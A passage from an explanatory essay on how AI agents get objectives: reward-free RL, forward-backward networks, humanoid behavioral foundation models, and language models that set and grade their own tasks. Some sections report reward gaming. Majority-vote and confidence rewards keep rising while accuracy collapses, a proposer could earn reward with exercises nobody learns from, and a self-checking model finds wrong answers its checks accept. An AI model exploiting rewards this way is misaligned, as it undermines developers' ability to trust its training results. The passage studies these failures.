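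An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only about H²SA/ε² episodes, so with 100 states, an agent that doesn't know its reward needs roughly a hundred times as much data. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms, all about equally likely. If the agent knows the reward, it needs to learn only the average value of ending up in those rooms. If any reward might come later, it has to learn which rooms are slightly more likely than others, because the reward might be for those rooms.

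The agent uses its records to estimate the probability of each transition, and then plans as if the estimates were true. It can ignore states that are very hard to reach, because a state that it could enter only once in a million episodes, whatever it did, would make almost no difference to any policy's expected reward.

### Exploration needs a criterion too

The agent has to reach the other states to collect data on them. The algorithm creates a temporary reward for each state at each step, which is 1 if the agent is in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. With 100 states and 20 steps, that makes 2,000 temporary rewards. The algorithm trains policies on each reward, then collects data by picking among all these policies at random.

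"Reward-free" therefore means free of the reward for the eventual task. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses the term in the same sense, since its algorithm computes an "exploration-driven reward function" for each episode. Jin and colleagues also analyse a version that gives a reward of 1 in states the agent doesn't yet know well and 0 elsewhere, a simple form of curiosity.

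An agent could avoid all of these rewards by acting at random, but this works only in fairly small or forgiving environments. Suppose a passage has 20 doors, each with two buttons, and the wrong button sends the agent back to the start. If an episode lasts 20 steps, a random agent gets through all the doors on average in one episode out of 1,048,576.

If the agent can visit every state that matters, it is reasonable to say that the temporary rewards hardly count as an objective. They favour no state over another, and the way the agent explores has little effect on the policy it later computes. But no agent can visit every web page or every arrangement of objects in a house. In environments that large, the rule for exploring determines what the agent will know when somebody gives it a task.

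### Turning a reward into a policy at once

Jin and colleagues' agent has to plan again for each reward. Other methods do most of the planning in advance, using discounted visit counts like those in the three-cell corridor. An agent can learn these counts before it has a reward.

In a large environment, the agent can't keep a count for every state, so it keeps totals for a short list of features φ(s). Researchers call the expected totals successor features:

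ψ(s, a) = E[φ(sₜ₊₁) + γφ(sₜ₊₂) + γ²φ(sₜ₊₃) + …]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of ψ. Suppose a delivery robot's features are distance covered and energy used. It has learned a fast policy with totals of 8 and 5, and a cautious one with totals of 5 and 1. If its owner rewards distance minus half the energy, the fast policy is worth 5.5 and the cautious one 4.5. If the owner later subtracts all the energy, they are worth 3 and 4, and the robot can switch to the cautious policy at once. But a reward for keeping off the grass isn't a weighted sum of distance and energy, so the robot can't use these totals to work out what either policy is worth under it.

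Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, remove the need for a person to choose the features. Their agent learns two networks, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. The forward network, F, describes where the agent is likely to go after an action, and the backward network, B, describes how it can reach a state. A further list of d numbers, z, labels a policy. Training pushes the networks towards

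F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ≈ discounted visits to s′ under policy z, relative to how common s′ is in the data

and policy z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Neither rule contains a reward from the environment.

When someone supplies a reward function r, the program averages r(s)B(s) over a sample of the states in its data to get z, the label of the policy to follow. F(s, a, z)ᵀz is then that policy's expected return under the new reward, and the policy always takes the action with the highest expected return. If F and B are exact, the policy is optimal without further training or planning.

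In Ms. Pac-Man, the method learned to reach positions on the screen about as well as an agent trained specifically to reach goals. After training, it could also handle tasks that the other agent could not, such as reaching one position while avoiding several others. Touati and Ollivier specified that task by subtracting a multiple of the forbidden positions' B values from the target's B value.

This training isn't quite as free of rewards as the formulas suggest, because the program trains the policy for randomly drawn values of z, and each z stands for some reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the method "pseudo reward-free". How well the agent is prepared also depends on which tasks people later give it. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that nobody knows the distribution of those tasks during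 training, so a designer who wants to optimise for them has to assume one.

In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) tested the method on 13 tasks, using data that various exploration programs had collected. With a good dataset, it reached 85% of the performance of agents that learned from the same data with the reward included.

The method in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* cannot optimize every reward with a network of practical size. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that F and B can be exact only if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. If d is smaller, the forecast of the best return can be wrong by any amount for some rewards. Their simpler method, which learns F and B for one fixed policy, improved performance by 24% on average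 over ten domains, but it is also an approximation. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) identifies another source of error. The usual way of computing z fits the reward over all states, so it can be inaccurate at the few states where the reward is high.

Touati and Ollivier had already acknowledged that the agent treats any reward unrelated to B as zero. They expected a small d to preserve long-range behaviour and blur local detail. In a maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped next to its goal. So the agent is better prepared for some goals than for others before anyone has named a goal.

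### Where human movement came in

The most impressive use of this method has been in humanoid control, though it relied on recordings of people. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) used about 29 hours of motion capture to train Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body. Another network learned to distinguish the recordings from the body's own movements, and the policies received a reward for movements that looked like the recordings.

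After training, the researchers gave Meta Motivo 45 reward functions for tasks such as jumping and moving forward. It scored 61% as high as agents trained separately on each one, and a larger version scored 72% as high. Human judges found Meta Motivo's movements more natural in 83% of comparisons on these tasks. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify what to do with the arms, and Meta Motivo learned such details from the recordings. It did worse at movements on the ground, which were very different from anything in the recordings. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) concludes that Meta Motivo's training method is not strictly unsupervised.

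In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) brought the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They used 40 recordings, each several minutes long, and added penalties for unsafe behavior, such as forcing its joints to their limits. An operator can then write a simple reward for crouching, walking at a certain speed or raising an arm, and the robot does it without retraining. *I-BFM* (2026) extends this to carrying, pushing and kicking objects, again with human help, in this case two datasets of motions.

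Four-legged robots lack large collections of this kind. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) first let a simulated one explore by following randomly chosen values of z. Its movements became less varied, and it dragged its feet. A hand-written reward for natural movement stopped the dragging but reduced exploration further, probably because the robot could score well on it while standing still. The researchers solved this by sending the robot towards states it had rarely reached, while keeping the movement reward. The resulting policies worked on a real robot without any motion capture.

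Hu and colleagues thus show that human recordings aren't essential, but they replaced the recordings with a written reward for how to move and a rule for what to explore. The movement reward only partly fits the narrow sense of "human-specified", because people wrote it by hand but not for any one task.

### Giving a goal state instead of a reward

A person can also show the agent a state to reach, such as an object in the right place, instead of writing a reward function. In contrastive reinforcement learning, a network learns from the agent's recorded experience to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn at random. The agent then prefers actions that are more likely to lead to the goal state. Every episode provides useful examples, even if the agent never gets near the goal.

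*A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) applies this to four difficult tasks in robotic manipulation and maze navigation. The agent always tries to reach the same hard goal while collecting data. It learns without demonstrations, hand-written rewards or intermediate goals, whereas earlier methods relied on frequent rewards or a series of easier goals.

Surprisingly, an agent with a single distant goal still explores. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to implicit rewards that come from the agent's learned description of states. As that description changes, these rewards encourage the agent to explore until it has found the goal, and then to return there.

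A person who chooses a goal state still specifies the objective, in the narrow sense of supplying the test of success. In Touati and Ollivier's method, asking for a state is the same as giving a reward for that state alone, and the program sets z to that state's B. But choosing a state is far less work than writing a reward that guides the agent there.

### Early experience for language agents

Language models that use websites and software often have no reward to learn from. A website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled it in correctly. Developers therefore usually train such agents to copy expert demonstrations, which don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently.

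Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from expert demonstrations. At each state, the agent tries several actions that the expert didn't take, and the program records the results. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the agent tried eight alternatives at each of 21,031 expert steps. Together with the expert's own actions, this gave 189,279 examples.

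They use such records in two ways. In the first, implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the state that follows an action. On a flight-booking site, for instance, it can learn that an invalid date produces an error message. The model then trains on the expert's actions as usual.

In self-reflection, the model compares the results of the expert's action with those of the alternatives and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It trains on both the explanation and the expert's action. In one example, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt instead of a $30 red one, and the model writes that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 limit.

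Both methods did better than imitation alone in all eight environments, for each of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B as success rates in per cent, except for SearchQA, which uses an answer-accuracy score.

| Environment | Imitation | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
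| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions needing several searches) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gains depend on seeing what the actions led to. When the researchers had the model explain the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate in WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Early experience also requires fewer demonstrations. It beat imitation of the full set with an eighth of the demonstrations in WebShop and half in ALFWorld. When the researchers then applied reinforcement learning in three environments that provide rewards, models that had started with early experience ended up performing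 better than those that had started with imitation.

But the method still relies on demonstrations to show which actions are good. Some came from people or other models, and some were optimal solutions supplied with the environment. For four environments that had none, the researchers generated demonstrations with help from language models. In self-reflection, the researchers prompt the model to justify why the expert's action is the most suitable, so the model never decides whether it is.

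In self-reflection, the model explains why the expert's action was better than the alternatives. This causes a problem when some alternatives are just as good. Zhang and colleagues found that self-reflection works best with two to four alternatives. With many more, some would also have led to success, and the model has to explain why an equally good action was worse. Without a reward, nothing in the training corrects that explanation.

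If the experts in WebShop had always bought the most expensive shirt, the agent could have tried the same clicks and seen the same pages, but it would have learned to overspend. The expert's choice at each step does the same job as a reward, so these agents do without a human-specified reward only in the narrow sense that nobody wrote one.

### Would a good enough world model supply its own goals?

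An agent can learn to predict without a reward because it can check each prediction against the next state. A designer has to choose what the agent predicts and how to measure its errors, but that measure ranks predictions, not actions. After a click, for example, the agent can use the page that appears to correct its forecast, but it can't tell from that page that it should have clicked on something else unless it already has a standard for comparing pages.

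One objection is that this applies only to crude models. A very good model of the world would include people, their plans and their reasons, so perhaps it would also contain the right goal.

Jin and colleagues' planner takes a dataset, a reward function and a desired accuracy as inputs. Even with perfect data, which would make its estimates of the transitions exact, it could not compute a policy without a reward function. Touati and colleagues likewise note that an agent with a reward-free world model has to plan again whenever someone specifies a reward.

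With forward-backward networks, if z is the label for a reward, −z is the label for its opposite. Networks that can make a robot stand on a certain spot can therefore also make it keep away from that spot, and more accurate networks would make the robot better at both.

A goal must still be chosen even when the agent's model includes people. As Byrnes argues, an agent can understand what people want without caring whether they get it, so a shopping agent could use the same forecast of a customer's reaction to please or annoy them.

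A more promising idea is for the agent to do what its model predicts someone in its position would do, much as a language model does after pretraining. This needs no reward, but the agent's behaviour depends on whose actions the model learned to predict. An agent whose model was trained on expert shoppers will shop like an expert, while one whose model was trained only on its own random clicks will keep clicking at random. The idea therefore works best with human data, which an agent that learns only from its own experience doesn't have.

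A world model can still help an agent or a person choose goals by showing that a goal is impossible or that two goals conflict. Someone who learns that a cheap flight involves a night on an airport floor may well stop wanting it, because they already care about sleep. A traveller who cared only about the price would book it anyway.

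## Language models that set and grade their own tasks

Agents that learn through early experience still need an expert's action at each step to show which behaviour is good. Other researchers have tried having language models write their own exercises and check their own answers. Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem several times and a program rewards the attempts that reach the correct answer. People normally have to collect thousands of problems with known answers for this training.

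Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did without that collection in *Absolute Zero*. Their system uses the same model as a proposer, which writes programming exercises, and as a solver, which attempts them. A Python interpreter runs the code to determine the right answers.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose the proposer writes a function that reverses a number's digits and adds the result to the original number. The exercise then has four steps.

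1. The system shows the model a few earlier exercises and asks for a different one. The model writes the function and picks 47 as the input.
2. The interpreter runs the function and gets 47 + 74 = 121. It runs the function again to check that the output stays the same. The system rejects exercises that crash, give varying outputs or use packages that could cause harm.
3. The solver sees the function and the input, and tries several times to predict the output.
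4. The interpreter compares each prediction with 121.

There are two other kinds of exercise. In one, the solver gets the function and the output, and has to find an input that produces that output. An answer of 29 would be correct here even though the proposer used 47, because 29 + 92 is also 121. In the other, the solver gets some inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write a function that also works on examples it wasn't given.

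The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

If the solver predicts 121 in two attempts out of eight, r̄ is 0.25 and the proposer gets 0.75. The solver gets 1 for each correct answer. It loses 0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format and 1 for a badly formatted one. For the proposer, an exercise that fails the checks in step 2 counts as badly formatted.

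This rule rewards the proposer most for exercises that the solver can barely do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. An exercise that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one it gets right half the time.

The rule is a stand-in for learning progress, but it measures difficulty rather than improvement. The proposer could write a function that multiplies two very long numbers and returns only whether one of the middle digits is odd. A solver that can't do the arithmetic will guess right about half the time, so the proposer can keep earning a reward of about 0.5 for exercises from which the solver learns nothing. This resembles the noisy-television problem, even though the interpreter has checked that the output isn't random.

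### Gains in code and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues started the system with one example, a function that returns its input unchanged, though they say the model could have started without it. The table shows average scores on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, before and after training. Qwen2.5-Coder is a family of open models from Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 is an open model from Meta.

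| Starting model | Code before | Code after | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 across code and maths, 1.8 points more than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 collected problems. All the exercises were about code, but the Qwen models improved most in maths. The gains depended heavily on the starting model, and Llama gained only about 3 points in each subject.

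Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined what the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models had learned. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when k was small but fewer when k was large, although the difference at large k wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

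Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play can't produce solutions that the original model gives zero probability. That limit is weak by itself, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the results with large k are better evidence.

The proposer's exercises became harder during training, while the model's outputs became less varied. Changing the proposer's reward to peak at a 50% success rate reduced final accuracy by 2%.

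*Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven combinations of rewards and checks on a similar coding task, and repeated the tests in a small artificial programming language. Without a check that the exercises ran, training collapsed irreversibly whatever the rewards were. When the solver's reward came only from its own outputs, giving the proposer access to the true answers even sped up the collapse.

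### What people still supplied

People wrote only one of Absolute Zero's exercises, the starting example, but they supplied nearly everything else. They built the pretrained model, chose the three kinds of exercise, wrote the prompts and listed the forbidden packages. They also designed Python, which determines the right answer to each exercise, and wrote the reward rules for both roles.

Absolute Zero's objective is therefore human-specified in the narrow sense, as AlphaProof's is, because people wrote the test of success.

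### Rewards for agreement and confidence

Many subjects have nothing like a code interpreter to check answers. For these, several groups have based the reward on how well a model's answers agree with one another, or on the model's confidence in them.

In majority voting, the model attempts a question several times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct:

r(y) = 1 if attempt y gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

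Another reward measures confidence. A language model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If an attempt is T tokens long and Hₜ is the entropy of the probabilities at step t, the reward is

r(y) = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33, using natural logarithms. If each has a probability of 50%, it is 0.69. The reward is higher when the entropy is lower, meaning the model is surer what to write next. Self-certainty is a similar reward that measures how far the probabilities of all tokens are from being equal.

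None of these formulas refers to a correct answer, so a model can earn a high reward for a mistake. Suppose a model attempts the sum 47 + 74. In 60% of attempts it fails to carry the 1 and answers 111, and in the other 40% it correctly answers 121. Majority voting will usually reward 111.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens next. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best policy under this reward gives it a new probability of

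p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training resists change. With β = 1, the share of attempts that answer 111 rises from 60% to 80%, then to 92% and 97%. The average reward rises by the same amounts, while accuracy falls from 40% to 3%. Real training moves only part of the way at each update, but in the same direction. If 121 had started with 60%, the same arithmetic would have raised accuracy to 97%.

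He et al. prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up always giving that answer. They extend the analysis to the confidence rewards and conclude that these all "sharpen" the model's initial preferences. Whether this helps depends on how often those preferences are right.

### R-Zero's questions without an answer key

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, combined majority voting with questions that a model sets itself. They start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes questions and the Solver answers them, and the Solver's most common answer serves as the correct one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the Challenger's reward as

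1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the probability of the Solver's most common answer. A question that the Solver answers the same way 60% of the time earns 0.8, and one on which it is split 50–50 earns the full 1. By this formula alone, asking whether red is nicer than blue could earn as much as a hard problem in algebra.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless reported that R-Zero raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer Qwen model, by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. *SPADE* (2026) notes that the improvement levels off after a few rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes this kind of stagnation partly to a lack of real variety, since later rounds return to earlier types of question and questions with different wording often require the same skills. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) addresses the problem by giving the Challenger examples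 written by people.

Nobody wrote R-Zero's questions, its answers or a test of whether an answer is true, so its objective is human-specified only in the broad sense, like that of a curious agent. Absolute Zero's objective is also human-specified in the narrow sense, because people wrote a test for its answers. That test keeps Absolute Zero from learning errors such as 47 + 74 = 111.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

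He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems using majority voting as the reward, and compared this with training on the true answers. They tested both versions on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the true answers. With further training, its reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

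They then tried to prevent the fall by tuning four training settings for each of five rewards. The model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with all the most stable settings combined, it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. A reward equal to the probability of the whole attempt made answers too short, since every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. The entropy rewards led to repetition, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

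To see what the early improvement consisted of, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems separately, 100 times each, with a confidence reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

Training on a wrong answer can still help with other problems. In one experiment, a model was trained separately on each of six problems for which its highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong. In every case, its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. Training seems to have made the model favor the answers it already tended to give more strongly in general, which helped where those answers were correct.

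When a model collapses depends mainly on which model training starts from. He and colleagues defined collapse as the point where less than 1% of the rewards agree with the true answers. Under settings chosen to speed it up, seven models collapsed between step 14 and step 195. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers, so developers could use a short, sped-up run to choose a model without any true answers.

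The number of training problems also matters. Over 600 training steps, the model stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. It even improved on competition problems after training on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorises answers to a small set without changing much else. They therefore recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small set of problems it has to solve, and found no collapse when they trained a model on a 40-problem competition.

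### Why more problems can make things worse

Sharpening explains why a model gets stuck on a wrong answer to one problem, but not why it collapses only when there are many problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that the problems affect one another through the parts of the network they share.

In Ding's simplest model, every problem is a yes-or-no question. The model's leaning on problem i is

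zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

A positive z favours yes and a negative z favours no. The term uᵢ is specific to problem i, v is shared by all the problems, and λ sets the weight given to v. Suppose the model leans slightly towards yes on half the problems and slightly towards no on the rest. Training on any problem changes its own uᵢ and the shared v.

If v drifts towards yes by chance, some undecided problems start to produce more yes votes, and those votes push v further the same way. A problem resists the drift once the model is sure enough of its answer, which with three attempts per problem means giving it a probability above 79%. When there are more problems, each one comes up less often and stays undecided for longer, so v has more time to drift. Ding derives a critical number of problems:

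N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial chance drift, and G is larger when the model starts out less sure. Doubling λ reduces the critical number to about a quarter of its previous value.

In one simulation the threshold was about 536 problems. Below it, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, the model gave the same answer to every problem, so its reward rose to almost 1 while accuracy fell to 50%.

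Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used for language models, to judge whether three digits have a larger sum than three others. A version that could not have a common lean towards one answer never collapsed. When Ding put a common lean back in, the collapses returned. This is good evidence that the common lean caused the collapses in that network.

The theory is less reliable for predicting collapse in advance. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs even though its initial measurements implied no risk. A bonus for keeping yes and no answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is not yet known whether the theory explains the threshold that He and colleagues found.

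### Gains from random rewards

An agent with random rewards in the three-cell corridor learned nothing useful, but some language models get better at mathematics when their rewards are random. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other families of open models.

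*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change a probability. If the limit is 20%, an action with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before clipping stops the update from raising it further. An action at 90% can't reach its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore restrains rare behaviour more than common behaviour, so random rewards can strengthen habits from pretraining. One such habit in the Qwen model, reasoning in a style that resembles computer code, happens to help with mathematics.

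*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives two rival explanations for the gains. The first is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1, and the gains largely disappeared on a newer competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also investigates how such training might activate memorised answers. The second is that strong models benefit for reasons unrelated to clipping, whose effect may be too small to explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

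Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model on prompts of random tokens, with coin tosses as rewards. When the prompts also included an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on separate problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but the results were very different without the instruction. The same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1, so the earlier failures may have been partly due to the prompts.

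The coin tosses are a more interesting exception to the inheritance argument than the corridor agent, because the model got better at mathematics even though nobody specified a reward for it. But the direction of the improvement must have come from somewhere else, most plausibly from the instruction and the human writing the model was pretrained on, which are both human contributions in the broad sense.

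These results also make other experiments harder to interpret. When a model improves after being rewarded for its own confidence, the improvement doesn't prove that it learned anything from the reward, since random rewards might have worked nearly as well. A fair test would include a run with random rewards and use several families of models.

### Another model as teacher and examiner

Most tasks have neither an interpreter nor a short final answer that could match across several attempts. In a video game, for instance, an agent might have to put out a campfire, and the game may give no signal of success that other software can read.

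*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional games using the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. The agent is a Gemini model trained further, mostly on recordings of people playing. To help it improve in an unfamiliar game, one copy of Gemini proposes tasks that seem achievable from the agent's current position. Another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

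The researchers tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game the agent had not previously trained on. They first fixed a set of tasks, such as gathering berries and opening a menu. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than experienced human players' average.

Those scores came from the same kind of judge that had trained the agent, so they could partly reflect the judge's biases. A second experiment, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, is more convincing. After the agent had practised by itself, the researchers gave it instructions for advancing through the game. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

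They also trained the agent in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a world model that produces environments a player can explore. The agent improved on most tasks in natural landscapes too, where it hadn't trained, though the Gemini judge again scored its performance.

### Whose standard does the judge apply?

No person judged the agent's attempts in ASKA. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) arrange training methods like this on a ladder with five levels, from people judging every answer to the model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all developing together. They stress that the ladder describes who does the work during training, and that people may still supply the objectives, data and tools even at the top level.

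SIMA 2's objective is human-specified in the narrow sense, because people wrote the test of success and a model applied it. That model follows a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted effort. The researchers adjusted the rubric's wording until the scores matched people's preferences between pairs of videos. They also told the task-setting model to concentrate on skills that help a player advance.

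A judge that had to decide without a rubric whether an attempt was good would be harder to classify. Nobody would have written the test, but the judge would still need some idea of what "good" means, and a language model gets such ideas from human writing.

A judge's marks could depend on the writing it was pretrained on. A judge pretrained mainly on the forums of players who race through games might give high marks to an agent that never stopped to build anything. One pretrained on the forums of people who design villages might give higher marks to a slow agent with a handsome settlement, even if both judges were equally accurate about the game. A judge with random weights would presumably give useless marks, even though random features were good enough for curious agents in most Atari games.

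Even if the judge is independent, the designers chose it and the agent had no say in the choice. One could argue for its independence on the grounds that people also learn their standards from others, yet we say they judge for themselves. A model might also combine what it has read into a standard that no writer held, which would weaken the link between the objective and any particular person's wishes.

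So when the judge is a model trained on human text, humans still specify the reward, but indirectly, and without a rubric they specify it only in the broad sense. This also makes the reward harder to check, because a person can read a reward function to see what it favours but can only look at a sample of a model's marks and hope that the rest are similar.

### When checking is easier than solving

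An agent whose judge learned from people is not necessarily limited to human ability, because checking an answer can be easier than finding one. The same argument applies when the judges are human raters.

He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 30 from 4, 6 and 9 takes some searching, but it is easy to check that (9 − 4) × 6 works. The model wrote a solution and then, in response to another prompt, judged whether it was correct, and this judgment was the model's reward.

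Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, learned more this way than from a reward for confidence. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate because the model found wrong answers that its own checks accepted. The accuracy of the checks then recovered, and the model's true success rate rose throughout.

The method's results depended on the model's earlier training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions raised its score from above 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts. The version without that training improved with only one of them.

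He and colleagues think such checks are more promising than confidence for long training runs. An interpreter or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves, and its verdict doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In their experiment, however, the model itself was the checker, so the checker's reliability could change during training, as the dip at step 200 shows.

The reply is a good answer to the worry about ability, but it doesn't change where the objective comes from. A model that can check whether an expression equals 30 can just as easily check whether it differs from 30, and somebody has to decide which result earns the reward.

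Checking an answer also isn't always easier than producing it. A reader can't confirm that a long history book contains no errors without redoing much of the historian's research. Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing and open-ended questions may have several good answers, and that which is best can depend on the context and on people's preferences. A model judging short stories can't check them by calculation, as it could a multiplication problem, so its marks depend much more heavily on the preferences it learned from human readers.

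## Homeostasis, active inference and survival as an objective

A language model that judges its own work gets its standards from human writing. A thirsty animal doesn't need them to know that it should drink, because its body constantly loses water and it will die if it doesn't drink. Some researchers conclude that an agent with a body to maintain already has an objective, so nobody has to supply a reward.

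### Reward as the relief of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow limits. Each quantity has a set point, which is its ideal level. The animal's drive is its distance from all the set points together:

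D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first quantity, h₁* is its set point, and m and n are numbers that the modeller picks. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal has enough water but is 4 units short of food. Its drive is the square root of 4⁴, or 16. A meal that restores one unit lowers the drive to 9, for a reward of 7. The same meal would give a reward of 3 if the animal were only 2 units short of food, and about 4.3 if it were 4 units short of both food and water. Food is therefore more rewarding when the animal is hungrier, and less rewarding when it is also thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin make n larger than m, and m larger than 1, to reproduce patterns like these in animal behaviour. With m = n = 1, the reward would be 1 in all three cases.

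They also prove that an animal that discounts future rewards maximises its return exactly when it minimises its discounted drive. Rearranging the return shows why:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it can raise the return only by lowering its drive later. Discounting is essential to this, because without it the rewards add up to the first drive minus the last, whatever happens in between. An animal whose drive went straight from 4 to 0 would earn 4, and so would one that nearly starved first, with its drive rising to 8 and staying there for a step before falling to 0. With γ = 0.9, the first still earns 4 but the second earns only about 2.5.

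The same reward can train an agent to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, researchers gave animals a cue each day and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the drive-reduction reward also learned this response, although nobody had written a reward for warming up.

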